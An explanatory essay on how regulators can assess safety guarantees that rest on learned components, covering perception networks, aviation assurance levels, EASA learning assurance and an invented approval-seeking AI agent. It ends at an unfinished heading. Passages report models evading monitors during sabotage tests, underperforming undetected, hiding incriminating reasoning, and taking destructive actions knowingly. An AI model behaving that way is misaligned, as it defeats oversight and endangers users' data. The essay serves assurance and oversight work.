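# How regulators should treat safety guarantees that rest on learned components

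## Why a learned component makes a safety guarantee conditional

A safety guarantee is a claim that a system will not cause some stated harm. Regulators have long approved aircraft, cars and medical devices on the strength of such claims, and for most of that time the software in those machines followed rules written by engineers. Many systems now contain a learned component (standards also call it an "AI element" or "machine learning constituent"), whose behaviour comes from training on data instead. A guarantee about such a system is usually conditional because it holds only if the learned component behaves as its designers expect, so an assessor needs different evidence to judge it.

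### A car that brakes if it detects the obstacle

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and must stop at least 5 metres short. A neural network classifies the camera images as "obstacle" or "no obstacle". A controller, which is ordinary software, applies the brakes only while the network's output is "obstacle". The car's stopping distance is v²/2a = 400/16 = 25 metres, so it stops in time if full braking begins at least 30 metres from the obstacle and continues until the car stands still.

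That is a very short proof. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) give a much longer one of the same kind. They used a theorem prover to show that a broad class of robot controllers never hits a stationary obstacle, even when the sensor readings carry an error of bounded size. The result holds "as long as the robot fits to the model", and they acknowledge that formal verification cannot show whether the model is realistic.

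The braking guarantee says that the car is safe if the network reports the obstacle before the car comes within 30 metres of it and keeps reporting it until the car has stopped. The proof shows that safety follows from this assumption, but gives no reason to believe the assumption itself. An assessor could check every line of the proof and still not know whether the network detects a grey van at dusk.

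Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, built nearly this system in a driving simulator, with a version of the object-detection network YOLO11 as the detector and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. The car braked only when the network detected the Prius. Starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, it crashed in 330 of 500 runs. That figure reflects the whole loop, including the thresholds at which the controller chose light or full braking, so the crashes cannot all be attributed to the network. The researchers could model the car and controller from the equations of motion, but for the network they had to gather 181,000 data points and estimate how often it detected the Prius at each distance. The safety bounds they then proved are still conditional, though on a narrower and more precise assumption about how much the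 detection rate varies within each stretch of road.

The general version of the problem appears in Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. They start from a controller that keeps a vehicle within a set of safe states when perception is perfect, and point out that the guarantee lapses once a real network supplies the perception, because such networks come with no specification of their errors. They worked with 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which learned perception did lead to a safety violation. Their analysis uses a "perception contract", a statement of which outputs the network may give in each true state of the world. A contract M must meet two conditions for every safe state x and every environment e that it covers:

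- Conformance: the network's output h(x, e) lies within M(x).
- Correctness: if the controller acts on any output within M(x), the next state is also safe.

Program analysis can prove correctness, but researchers have had to check conformance by comparing the contract with data, which does not prove it. When Miao and colleagues added a correction step built on such contracts, the vehicle stayed safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios. They attributed the other 12 to probable failures of conformance.

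Other researchers have looked for the weakest A that would still guarantee safety. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a method that works backwards from the safety of the whole system, in this case a taxiing aircraft, to the sequences of network predictions that would guarantee it. Engineers can then use those sequences as requirements for the network. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) argues that under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of safe driving distances, only a sensing failure could lead to an accident if other road users behave within assumed limits. Missing an object 50 metres off the side of the road need not count as such a failure. This narrows A usefully but does not make it true. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) describes one real case in which a vehicle's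 perception system failed to detect a truck in its path, and another in which unstable classifications led a system to ignore a pedestrian.

Guarantees about AI agents can have the same form. Suppose the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) claims that its agent will not take a destructive action on a customer's system without approval. If a trained model decides which actions count as destructive, the developer can guarantee only that no destructive action will go ahead unapproved if the model recognises them all. Ordinary code can block the actions the model flags until someone approves them. But the condition is harder to define than it was for the car, because "destructive" is a judgement that depends on the customer, whereas 30 metres can be measured.

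### How regulators assure ordinary software

Ordinary software can also fail, but unlike with learned components, engineers have an established way to check whether it does what they intended. The best-known version is DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software that both American and European regulators accept. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reconstructs the argument implicit in DO-178C.

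Engineers begin with what the aircraft system must do and derive requirements for the software. For more critical software, they refine these into detailed low-level requirements, from which they write the code. At each step they must show that the lower layer satisfies the one above, and they keep trace links between the two. An assessor can therefore start from a requirement such as "apply full braking when the time to collision falls below a set value" and find the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The assessor can also start from the code, and a line that traces to no requirement is suspect.

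Engineers check their tests by measuring coverage, which is how much of the code ran during testing. A line that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. The coverage requirement gets stricter as the harm a failure could cause increases. For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in each decision has its proper effect. Less critical software needs only tests that run every statement, or no coverage measurement.

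This method lacks a worked-out theory. For many of the objectives in DO-178C, Holloway and Graydon found no stated reason why meeting them is enough. They recall that the committee that wrote the standard broadly agreed on which objectives were needed but disagreed about why. This did little harm while the kind of software stayed the same, but a regulator who now wants an equivalent for learned components cannot look up what each objective was meant to achieve.

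### What breaks when the behaviour is learned

The difficulties start with the requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour of a learned component comes from training and not from "shall" statements. An engineer can write "the network shall detect pedestrians" but cannot refine that sentence, step by step, into rules about pixels, so training examples take the place of those rules.

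Traceability also fails, because the behaviour depends on the network's weights, the numerical parameters that training sets, and people cannot read these as they read code. No engineer can point to the weights that implement "detect pedestrians in rain", so that requirement cannot be traced to a specific part of the network.

Coverage fails in a less obvious way, because the measurement still works and the result looks excellent. The code that runs a network is mostly the same series of multiplications and additions for every image. Run it once and nearly all of it has run. *DeepXplore*, a 2017 study of network testing, found that *DeepXplore* (2017)

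Ten randomly picked inputs were enough to run every line of the test networks' code. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, gives the number as one.

Researchers therefore tried counting neurons, the network's individual computing units, instead of lines of code. The resulting coverage depends heavily on what counts as exercising a neuron. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. *DeepXplore* counted a neuron only when its output passed a threshold, and by that stricter measure the same ten inputs never covered more than 34% of a network. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can bring neuron coverage close to 100%, that two are enough for one small network that reads handwritten digits, and that faulty behaviour still turns up after coverage is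 complete.

The choice of threshold is only part of the reason. In written code, a fault often sits in a particular line, so running that line may reveal it. But a network misses a pedestrian because of a combination of values across many neurons, each of which may have been active in hundreds of earlier tests, in other combinations. An assessor therefore learns almost nothing from full coverage about the combinations that nobody tried.

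SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) assessed whether existing aerospace standards were compatible with machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. Those methods still apply to the software and hardware that run the network, and a regulator has no reason to waive them.

### The terms an assessor needs

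The British Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. For the car, the safety case would combine the braking proof with test results for the network and explain why the two together are enough. The official definition also describes the case as compelling and valid. Holloway and Graydon sensibly omit those adjectives, because a safety case that nobody has evaluated yet is still a safety case, even if it is a bad one.

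The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system or component is meant to work, such as "paved roads, daylight, up to 50 kilometres per hour". An assurance level sets how rigorous the evidence for a component must be, based on the harm its failure could cause. A network that triggers emergency braking would need a higher level than one that suggests a cruising altitude to a pilot. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safeguards, including the chance that the assumptions are wrong. For a car, it includes the risk from a pedestrian whose clothing resembles nothing in the training data, even if no one has thought of that case.

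### Process, performance and safety

A developer may tell a regulator that it followed the proper process, that the component performed well in tests, or that the whole system is safe. These claims need different evidence, and a regulator can easily accept one in place of another.

Records can show that a developer followed a process, but not that the process had the right goal. Holloway and Graydon stress that correctness and safety differ, and that DO-178C can treat correct software as safe only because a separate safety assessment supports the requirements. A developer who follows the guidance faithfully may still correctly implement bad requirements. The gap between correctness and safety is wider for learned components because so much of their intended behaviour never appears in a requirement. The FAA has a related concern that the industry's joint standard for machine learning, which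 was still in draft when Bezzecchi and colleagues described it, puts too much emphasis on how developers build the model and too little on evaluating the model that goes into the aircraft.

Good test results are better evidence about behaviour, but only for the conditions of the test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American crash-testing body, had given the 2023 Honda CR-V an "advanced" rating for avoiding pedestrians at night. Its standard test used dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that when researchers put reflective strips on a dummy's limbs, in a pattern like the one road workers wear, neither the CR-V nor a Mazda CX-5 slowed at all under any of the lighting conditions they tried. A Subaru Forester with the top rating avoided the dummy in all but one run of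 the study, so the ratings had some value. IIHS does not know why the other two cars failed, and it tested complete cars rather than their detection software alone. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* summarises later tests by the motoring organisation AAA, which found that night-time avoidance had risen from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, but that the effect of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

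The claim that the whole system is safe needs an argument about hazards, safeguards and conditions of use, with test results as one part of it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare this with aerospace, where confidence comes from engineering decisions throughout development as well as from test flights without a crash. They criticise much of the work on safety cases for frontier models for relying on the developer having found no problems at the point of release. The logic of this criticism seems right, although they also credit that work with rigorous evaluation methods. In the agent example, the developer might show that it followed its own safety policy and that the agent sought approval in every one of a thousand test tasks. The customer's data could still be at risk, depending on the agent's permissions, what the test tasks left out and whether anyone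 kept a backup.

An assessor who receives a conditional guarantee therefore begins by listing the learned components it depends on, then decides how much may rest on each and what each must achieve. The assessor then judges the test results, checks what still depends on the learned components despite the proofs and runtime guards (separate mechanisms that can override a component in operation), and adds up the remaining risk. Because models change and developers control most of the evidence, the assessor must also decide how to approve changes, what the developer must disclose and who will audit the claim. The regulator can then decide whether to grant, limit or withdraw permission.

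## Listing the learned components behind a safety claim

The assessor first writes the claim as one sentence that could turn out to be false, and asks what must be true for it to hold. The assessor then asks the same question of each answer until reaching a fact that someone can check, a written rule, or a learned component. For the braking car, one answer is that the brakes can deliver 8 metres per second squared, which an engineer can measure on a track. Another is that the controller brakes while the network's output is "obstacle", which is a written rule that ordinary software assurance covers. A third is that the network can report the obstacle from 30 metres away. That ability comes from training, so the assessor has reached a learned component and stops there.

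Each learned component then gets a row in a dependency list, a table that records the component's task, what the safety claim assumes about it, the evidence for that assumption, and what happens if the assumption is false.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step procedure for AI, modelled on Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, a safety engineering method in which engineers ask how each part of a machine can fail and with what result. The developer first describes everything it wants to deploy, including people and ordinary software, and then names the outcomes that must not happen. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that companies allowed to retrain the model will keep to the terms of service. It then divides the system into subsystems, asks whether any of them could cause a forbidden outcome alone, and finally asks what they could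 cause together. That last step is easy to skip when the subsystems are listed in a table, because each row describes one subsystem separately.

An assessor who asks what must be true for the safety claim to hold will find the learned components that run in the product, but can miss the ones that produced the evidence. For every entry in the evidence column, the assessor also has to ask how the developer knows it is true and whether a model supplied the answer.

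### An agent that asks before it deletes

A developer might claim that its AI agent will not take a destructive action on a customer's system without approval. It might define "destructive" as deleting data, overwriting it or stopping a service in a way the customer cannot undo. In this case a model has to judge which commands meet that definition, since the command that removes a temporary file looks much like the one that removes the only copy of the accounts.

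The developer has more choice in defining "approval". If it means that a named employee of the customer clicked "approve" for this particular action, ordinary code can check it. If the system may infer approval from the conversation, a model has to judge whether it was given, which is hard for models to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that sends its riskier actions to a language-model classifier for approval instead of to a person. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated that as permission to overwrite the change's history on the server.

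An approval button removes this learned dependency but makes safety depend on a busy person. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session that included one request to run a plainly dangerous command, and 910 of them approved it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than an owner would, and Anthropic was arguing for its classifier. Still, each of those 910 approvals would satisfy the developer's claim as worded. A regulator concerned about data loss should either ask for a claim about it or record the further assumption that approvers read what they approve.

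If the developer chooses the button, every action must pass through a gateway, the classifier must flag every destructive action, and the gateway must hold flagged actions until someone clicks. Only the classifier is learned, but the assessor should check the gateway too. In Anthropic's system, edits to files inside the project folder skip the classifier, on the reasoning that developers can review and reverse them, so improving the classifier would not catch a destructive edit there. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts, found a much higher miss rate than the 17% Anthropic had reported on 52 real cases, and attributed much of the gap to unscreened file edits. The harder prompts would have raised the miss rate anyway.

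The developer also cites the agent's training, which taught it to ask first, and a monitor, which is another model that reads the logs of finished sessions and alerts staff. Its evidence for the training is a thousand test tasks in which the agent always sought approval. When asked how it knows this, the developer explains that an AI grader read all the transcripts and passed them, so the grader also goes on the list, which now has four rows.

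| Learned component | Task | What the claim assumes | Evidence | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Ask before a destructive action | It recognises such actions and asks on customers' systems as it did in tests | 1,000 test tasks, all graded as passes | Only the classifier stands between the action and the data |
| Action classifier | Flag destructive actions before they run | It receives every action and flags each destructive one | Past actions that staff labelled by hand | The action runs unless the agent asked first |
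| Log monitor | Find unapproved destructive actions afterwards | The logs are complete and it recognises the damage in them | Incidents that staff planted in logs | Staff do not hear of the loss, and it may happen again |
| Test grader | Pass or fail each test transcript | It fails every transcript that contains an unapproved destructive action | None offered | Nothing visible happens, but the 1,000 passes lose their value |

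The agent and the classifier can each prevent a deletion if the other fails. The monitor cannot, because it receives the record of the deletion only after the data has gone. It can help show that such actions are rare, or stop a second one, but a developer would be wrong to count it as a third barrier against the first. The monitor's row also depends on the agent's row, because a monitor that works on an agent that makes honest mistakes may not work on one that hides them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the safety tests of that model, says that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage tasks.

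### The component most easily missed

Assessors can easily overlook the grader because customers never run it. It doesn't appear in a diagram of the product, and its mistakes weaken the evidence in another row without breaking anything on a customer's system.

In a real case from the Astra card, OpenAI reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (34 against 73), in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. "Serious" here includes deleting data from cloud storage without asking, so the figure bears on much the same claim as the invented one. OpenAI took past tasks and had each model continue them, while a language model simulated the responses of the tools that the agents called. To check realism, GPT-5.6 Sol compared simulated sessions with real ones, and it picked Astra's simulated session as the real one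 42.6% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A monitor then labelled the behaviour. The comparison therefore relies on a learned simulator, a learned realism judge and a learned monitor, as well as the two models under test.

OpenAI discloses all of this, so an assessor can list it. The monitor is the most worrying of the three because it judged behaviour from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write anything incriminating there. Some of the fall from 73 to 34 could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor no longer recognises. Astra also did better in most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is less certain than the two counts suggest.

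Anthropic compared its classifier with human approval in two ways. In one comparison, it used a model to grade harm in real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, and found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The other was an experiment with paid testers, which needed no grader because the planted command was dangerous by design and the research vendor only had to record who approved it. An assessor should prefer evidence that doesn't depend on a grader where a developer can get it.

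How far to trust a grader depends on what it has to judge. *ShellBench*, a test of agents on everyday tasks, used an AI judge for 90 of its 100 tasks and had people re-mark a sample of the verdicts. On safety criteria, *ShellBench* (2026) reports, they confirmed 81 of the judge's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails. Most of the errors were therefore false alarms, which waste time but hide nothing. The same numbers also mean that people found 13 real safety failures and the judge had passed three of them. (The researchers drew the sample separately from passes and fails, so three in 13 need not be the judge's general miss rate.)

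In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, AI judges agreed strongly with people on narrow checks, such as whether the agent had left its environment intact. They struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log. Judging whether an agent had approval for its actions seems closer to this harder task. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that judges were more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on bad advice in regulated fields such as finance, and that different judges often disagreed about the same output.

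Developers know that grader errors can affect safety test results. When one version of GPT-5.2 scored below its predecessor on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), OpenAI attributed part of the drop to grader errors. A similar test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gets harder to interpret as the number of attacks rises, because both the model and the grader have to withstand every attack.

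### Which tools need evidence of their own

A developer may use dozens of AI tools in preparing a safety case, and a regulator who demanded a full file on each would learn too little to justify the effort. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposes a way to decide which tools need qualification, which means showing with evidence that a tool is fit for the job. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper is a non-binding discussion document about tools used by approved aviation organisations, but the rule applies well elsewhere because it depends on what people do with an output, not on how the tool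 works.

Fully verifying the agent's grader would require people to re-mark all thousand transcripts, but re-marking fifty is a reasonable start on qualifying it. Often the developer can do better by using less AI. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed standard for testing agents, treats checks in ordinary code as the ideal default wherever the outcome is definite, such as whether a file exists, and leaves AI graders the questions that code cannot settle. Since approval in the example is a recorded click, a script can compare the test system before and after each task and look for deletions with no recorded approval. The grader would then be needed only for damage that the script does not recognise. A second AI grader is a weaker substitute for the script. If the same company trained both graders on similar data, an assessor has little reason to call the check independent.

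AI-written safety analysis partly passes the test. If a model drafts the list of hazards for the agent, a reviewer can check every hazard on the list but cannot find the missing ones by reading it. The developer therefore still relies on the model for completeness, unless a separate team has drawn up its own list. A formal proof is better because proof-checking software can verify every step, whoever wrote it, and people need only confirm that the theorem is the one the safety case needs. Clymer and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, which they call a deference argument, in which AI advisers assert that another AI system is safe and the evaluators accept their judgement. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to need this kind of argument eventually, for systems too complex for people to assess. Under EASA's rule, such an adviser would need the most demanding qualification.

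Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, are harder to classify. Many of them are learned components too, and there is usually no independent record to check them against. In its June 2026 assessment of the model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The lack of an independent record matters less here because the finding counts against the model, and a regulator can act on a warning from an unqualified tool. If a developer used the same tool to argue that its model was safer because it had no such awareness, the argument would rely on the tool, and the tool would need to be qualified.

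EASA advises authorities to find out where AI is already used in safety-related work, including their own. If an assessor reads only a model's summary of a long safety case, the assessment depends on that model, so the model belongs on the list of learned components.

### What frontier safety cases rest on

Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for safety cases in their published safety frameworks. Most such cases so far are sketches by researchers. They use a few standard arguments, each of which depends on different components.

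In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot do the harm. In the version that Clymer and colleagues describe, a red team (people paid to attack the system) devises tasks that any dangerous model should manage, the developer trains the model specifically to do them, and the model still fails. This argument depends on how learned components behave, although it may not seem to. It assumes that the extra training brought out whatever the model can do, that the scoring was right, and that the model did not fail on purpose. When Astra was prompted to underperform in tests, it could do so undetected by monitors built to catch deliberate underperformance. The developer in the example cannot use an inability argument, because an agent that can maintain a database can also delete it.

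Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer turns to a safeguard argument, also called a control argument, that other measures will prevent the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes this switch for deliberate misuse. The fullest worked case is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues. Its hypothetical developer trains its assistant to refuse harmful requests, screens inputs and outputs with classifiers, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reports of jailbreaks and updates the models every 24 hours. The assistant and the classifiers are learned. If a classifier also decides which requests are suspicious, the account bans are only as reliable as that classifier. The safety case also includes a numbered sub-claim that the model must behave in the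 evaluation as it will in deployment. Many developers would leave that assumption unwritten, and it belongs in the agent's row.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could do the harm but claims that it will not. The argument depends almost entirely on the model's training and on every grader used to test that training. Clymer and colleagues single out two weaknesses: use may differ from testing, and an input too rare to appear in tests may still appear among millions of users. In 2024 they thought that making the argument for advanced systems would probably require fundamental research advances. Yet *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) expects developers to need it increasingly, because inability and safeguard arguments both assume that the model's abilities stay below some level. OpenAI has already moved in this direction with Astra. It calls Astra's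 underlying alignment the main lever against harm and treats monitoring as an additional layer.

The invented claim combines the last two kinds of argument. The agent's row is a trustworthiness argument, and the classifier's row is a safeguard argument. The grader supports the trustworthiness argument but belongs to neither kind.

### The dispute over their form

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that frontier safety cases have taken the name from safety engineering but too little of the method. The 2024 framework recommended safety cases partly because six British industries use them. Feakins and colleagues point out that the recommendation doesn't carry over unless those industries' techniques do. They object that one published template places test evidence directly under a claim without arguing why the evidence supports it. They also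 find the hazard analysis thin. They ask whether, if a catastrophe means thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only when the losses reach that level. If the agent deleted one firm's records, that would not be a catastrophe, so a safety case written only against catastrophes would never consider it.

Their broadest objection is to relying on tests at the point of release, because of the timing. In British defence practice, the safety case begins with the design, continues until the system is scrapped, and records what engineers did about each hazard.

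Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) defend new forms in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, though not in reply to the York paper. They argue that the classical method assumes precise specifications, known ways of failing and a stable design. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, often have no correct answer to compare its output with, and may build on another company's model that changes without notice. Lee and colleagues conclude that classical logic is insufficient on its own, but they do not reject it. The misuse case also addresses part of the objection about timing. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues have the red team keep attacking after release, and commit the developer to act before the estimated risk passes a set threshold. But they say much less about decisions made while the model was being built.

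Feakins and colleagues have the stronger argument on that point. A developer may be unable to name every hazard before training, but it can still keep a record from the first day, and a dependency list drawn up only at release will miss components used earlier. Suppose an AI model scored the agent's answers during training, and the same model later graded the thousand test tasks. The agent may have learned to give answers that the model wrongly accepts, and those answers would pass the tests every time.

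## Limiting how much may rest on a learned component: aviation

Once the dependency list is complete, the assessor decides how much harm the failure of each item may be allowed to cause. Aviation regulators do this before they look at any test results. They grade the harm that a component's failure could cause and, for now, reject learned components above a certain grade. Risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would cause, so a regulator that cannot yet establish the likelihood can still limit the harm.

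### The levels and the effects behind them

Engineers assign each aircraft function that affects safety a development assurance level based on what its failure could do in flight. A level A failure could be catastrophic, which normally means the loss of the aircraft and many deaths. A level B failure could be hazardous, which means a few people might die or be seriously injured, or the crew might be too overloaded to fly accurately. A level C failure is major, with clearly reduced safety margins, a heavier crew workload and perhaps some injuries. A level D failure is minor, and the crew can handle it with slightly more work.

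DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. The big drop in effort is therefore between C and D, and a developer at level C already meets most of the objectives for the most critical software.

A component's assurance level reflects what depends on the component, not how good it is. A network that suggests altitudes to a pilot would need a higher level if the autopilot followed its suggestions without a human check.

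### Where the cap falls

EASA's concept paper of March 2024, which is non-binding guidance, states that EASA will initially accept a component trained by supervised learning (from labelled examples) only if it contains nothing at level A or B. For unsupervised learning (from unlabelled examples), EASA accepts only level D. It gives as reasons that aviation has little operating experience with EASA's guidance on learned components, and that there is no agreed way yet to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the top levels.

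EASA also forbids developers to lower the level of any item inside the learned part of a system. In ordinary aerospace practice, engineers can sometimes build a level B function from two independent items that each meet only level C, because both would have to fail. Without the ban, a developer could train two networks for a level B function, call each one level C and stay within the cap. But two networks trained on similar images may well miss the same runway. Bezzecchi and colleagues read the ban as also stopping a developer from claiming a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

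The aviation industry is drafting a joint standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, with a similar limit. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the drafting committee, describes a first issue that covers only supervised learning, only models that stop learning before they enter service, and only levels up to C. If the hazard assessment gives a higher level, the developer cannot use the standard.

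The two limits agree for aircraft but differ for air traffic systems, which have their own two scales, AL and SWAL. Grade 1 is the strictest on both scales.

| Effect of failure in an aircraft | Aircraft level | Equivalent air traffic levels | EASA's 2024 limit, supervised learning | ED-324 draft, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | AL 1, SWAL 1 | Refused | Outside the standard |
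| Hazardous | B | AL 2 | Refused | Outside the standard |
| Major | C | AL 3, SWAL 2 | Accepted in aircraft, refused in air traffic systems | Covered |
| No equivalent | None | AL 4, SWAL 3 | Accepted | Covered |
| Minor | D | AL 5, SWAL 4 | Accepted | Covered |

An AL 3 tool for air traffic controllers could therefore comply fully with the draft standard and still fall outside what EASA accepts. A control centre's software affects many aircraft at once, which could justify the stricter limit, but the grading of harm should already account for that. EASA will have to resolve the mismatch if it adopts the standard, because it will recognise ED-324 only if the document serves both aircraft and air traffic systems.

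### Learning assurance, step by step

Even below the cap, developers must justify using a learned component. Where parts of conventional software assurance do not work for these components, EASA substitutes "learning assurance", a planned set of activities meant to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The activities must also show that the component meets its requirements and performs adequately on data it was not trained on.

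Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V, in which requirements run down the left arm to the code and tests climb the right arm back to the requirements. Learning assurance joins two Vs into a W. In the first, the developer prepares data, trains a model and verifies it. In the second, the developer turns that model into the version that will run in the aircraft, and verifies it again. Take a network that finds the runway in camera images during an approach. (EASA worked through a visual landing guide as one of its test cases, with the company Daedalean.)

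The developer starts by drawing a boundary around the model and the ordinary code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. EASA calls everything inside the boundary the AI/ML constituent. Code that crops and brightens each image belongs inside, because changing it changes what the network receives. The established methods still apply outside the boundary. The cap covers everything inside it, including the ordinary code, so EASA refuses level A and B items there.

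The requirements and the operational design domain come next. The constituent's domain needs more detail than the aircraft's, with ranges for properties such as image brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. It can also be narrower. If the landing system has to work in weather that the network does not cover, something else must handle those approaches.

The data then have to match that domain. EASA expects the developer to know where each image came from, who labelled it and to what standard, and what was done to it before it entered the training set. To check for gaps, the developer can divide the domain into cells, one for each combination of conditions, and count the images in each. Five conditions with ten ranges each already give 100,000 cells. Even then, the cells don't capture everything, since EASA concedes that nobody can list every background that might appear in an image.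 In most cases EASA expects the completeness check to need extensive expert judgement, so an assessor should ask who the experts were and what they decided, as well as how many images there are.

The developer splits the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the other two. EASA warns that if the model fails its test and the developer goes back to adjust it, the test set may no longer be independent, and the developer may need to collect a new one.

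Before training starts, the developer records the model's design, the training method, and the performance and robustness it will accept. Setting these targets in advance makes them harder to change once the results are in. The developer also provides a bound on how much worse the model may do on unseen data, shows that it can repeat the training with a similar result, and confirms that the model cannot keep learning in service.

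To verify the trained model, the developer tests it against each requirement, then with noise added to the images, then in adverse conditions such as snow or fog. Further tests use images from outside the domain and images designed to fool the network. EASA replaces code coverage, which reveals little about a network, with performance results that cover every pair of conditions in the domain. This is an improvement, because a network that handles darkness and rain separately may fail when they occur together. But ten conditions form 120 groups of three as well as 45 pairs, and tests of every pair could still miss a failure that occurs only when darkness, rain and a wet lens combine.

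The second V exists because the deployed model differs slightly from the one that passed these tests. Engineers train the model on powerful computers, then remove the parts needed only for training, convert the file to another format and often simplify the arithmetic to suit a small onboard processor. Any of these steps can change the outputs. EASA requires the developer to set in advance how far the two versions may differ, run the test set again on the deployed version, and explain any difference in the results. If a simplification changes the model's behaviour, the developer has to return to the first V and verify the simplified model there. Some hardware makes the comparison harder. Graphics processors, for example, may not perform operations in the same order every time, and EASA acknowledges that existing hardware guidance does not cover this.

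Ordinary software development has no direct equivalent of this last check, and people outside aviation could adopt it with little effort. If a frontier developer tests one version of a model but serves customers a compressed one, it can't assume the test results apply to the compressed version unless it has compared the two.

### When nobody can fully examine the model

EASA's concept paper anticipates that for some applications developers will be unable to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective for learning assurance and explainability. The developer must then judge whether the gap leaves too much residual risk and, if so, add a further layer of protection. This might be a runtime guard that hands over to a conventional backup, or a switch that lets the pilot turn the function off. EASA thinks developers are more likely to need such a layer the more critical the component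 is and the more authority it has.

EASA lets this extra protection make up for an incomplete examination of the model, but not for an incomplete safety assessment or weak information security. A developer who has not worked out what happens when the runway network fails cannot use a monitor as a substitute, because nobody would know what the monitor has to prevent.

The arrangement depends heavily on the developer's candour, since the developer is the first to judge whether its own coverage is sufficient. An assessor should ask the developer to list each objective it met only in part and the protection that compensates for the shortfall, because a general statement that the system includes a monitor does not show that the monitor addresses the gap.

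### A small network that suggests a cruising altitude

The FAA has already agreed on how one company, Collins Aerospace, can show that a neural network meets its rules. Collins makes a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. A compact neural network replaced a conventional algorithm that needed a lot of computation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company and the FAA deliberately chose an undemanding application. The function is level D, and a pilot decides whether to follow each suggestion.

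Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design and operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and test results against the requirements. Collins and the FAA then negotiated an issue paper, which records how an applicant may show compliance when existing guidance does not settle the question. The approved paper applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. The network is only one part of a larger piece of software, but the FAA did not reduce the required assurance work for that reason.

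The case shows that a regulator can approve a method for a learned component without writing a new rule. It is much weaker evidence that the method would work higher up the scale, because a poor suggestion from this network would probably just waste fuel. The case was also technically easy because the conventional algorithm still exists, so engineers can presumably calculate the right answer for as many test flights as they like. Nobody has an algorithm that gives the right answer for every image of a runway, and the developer of the invented AI agent has none that identifies every destructive command.

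### Standards first or cases first

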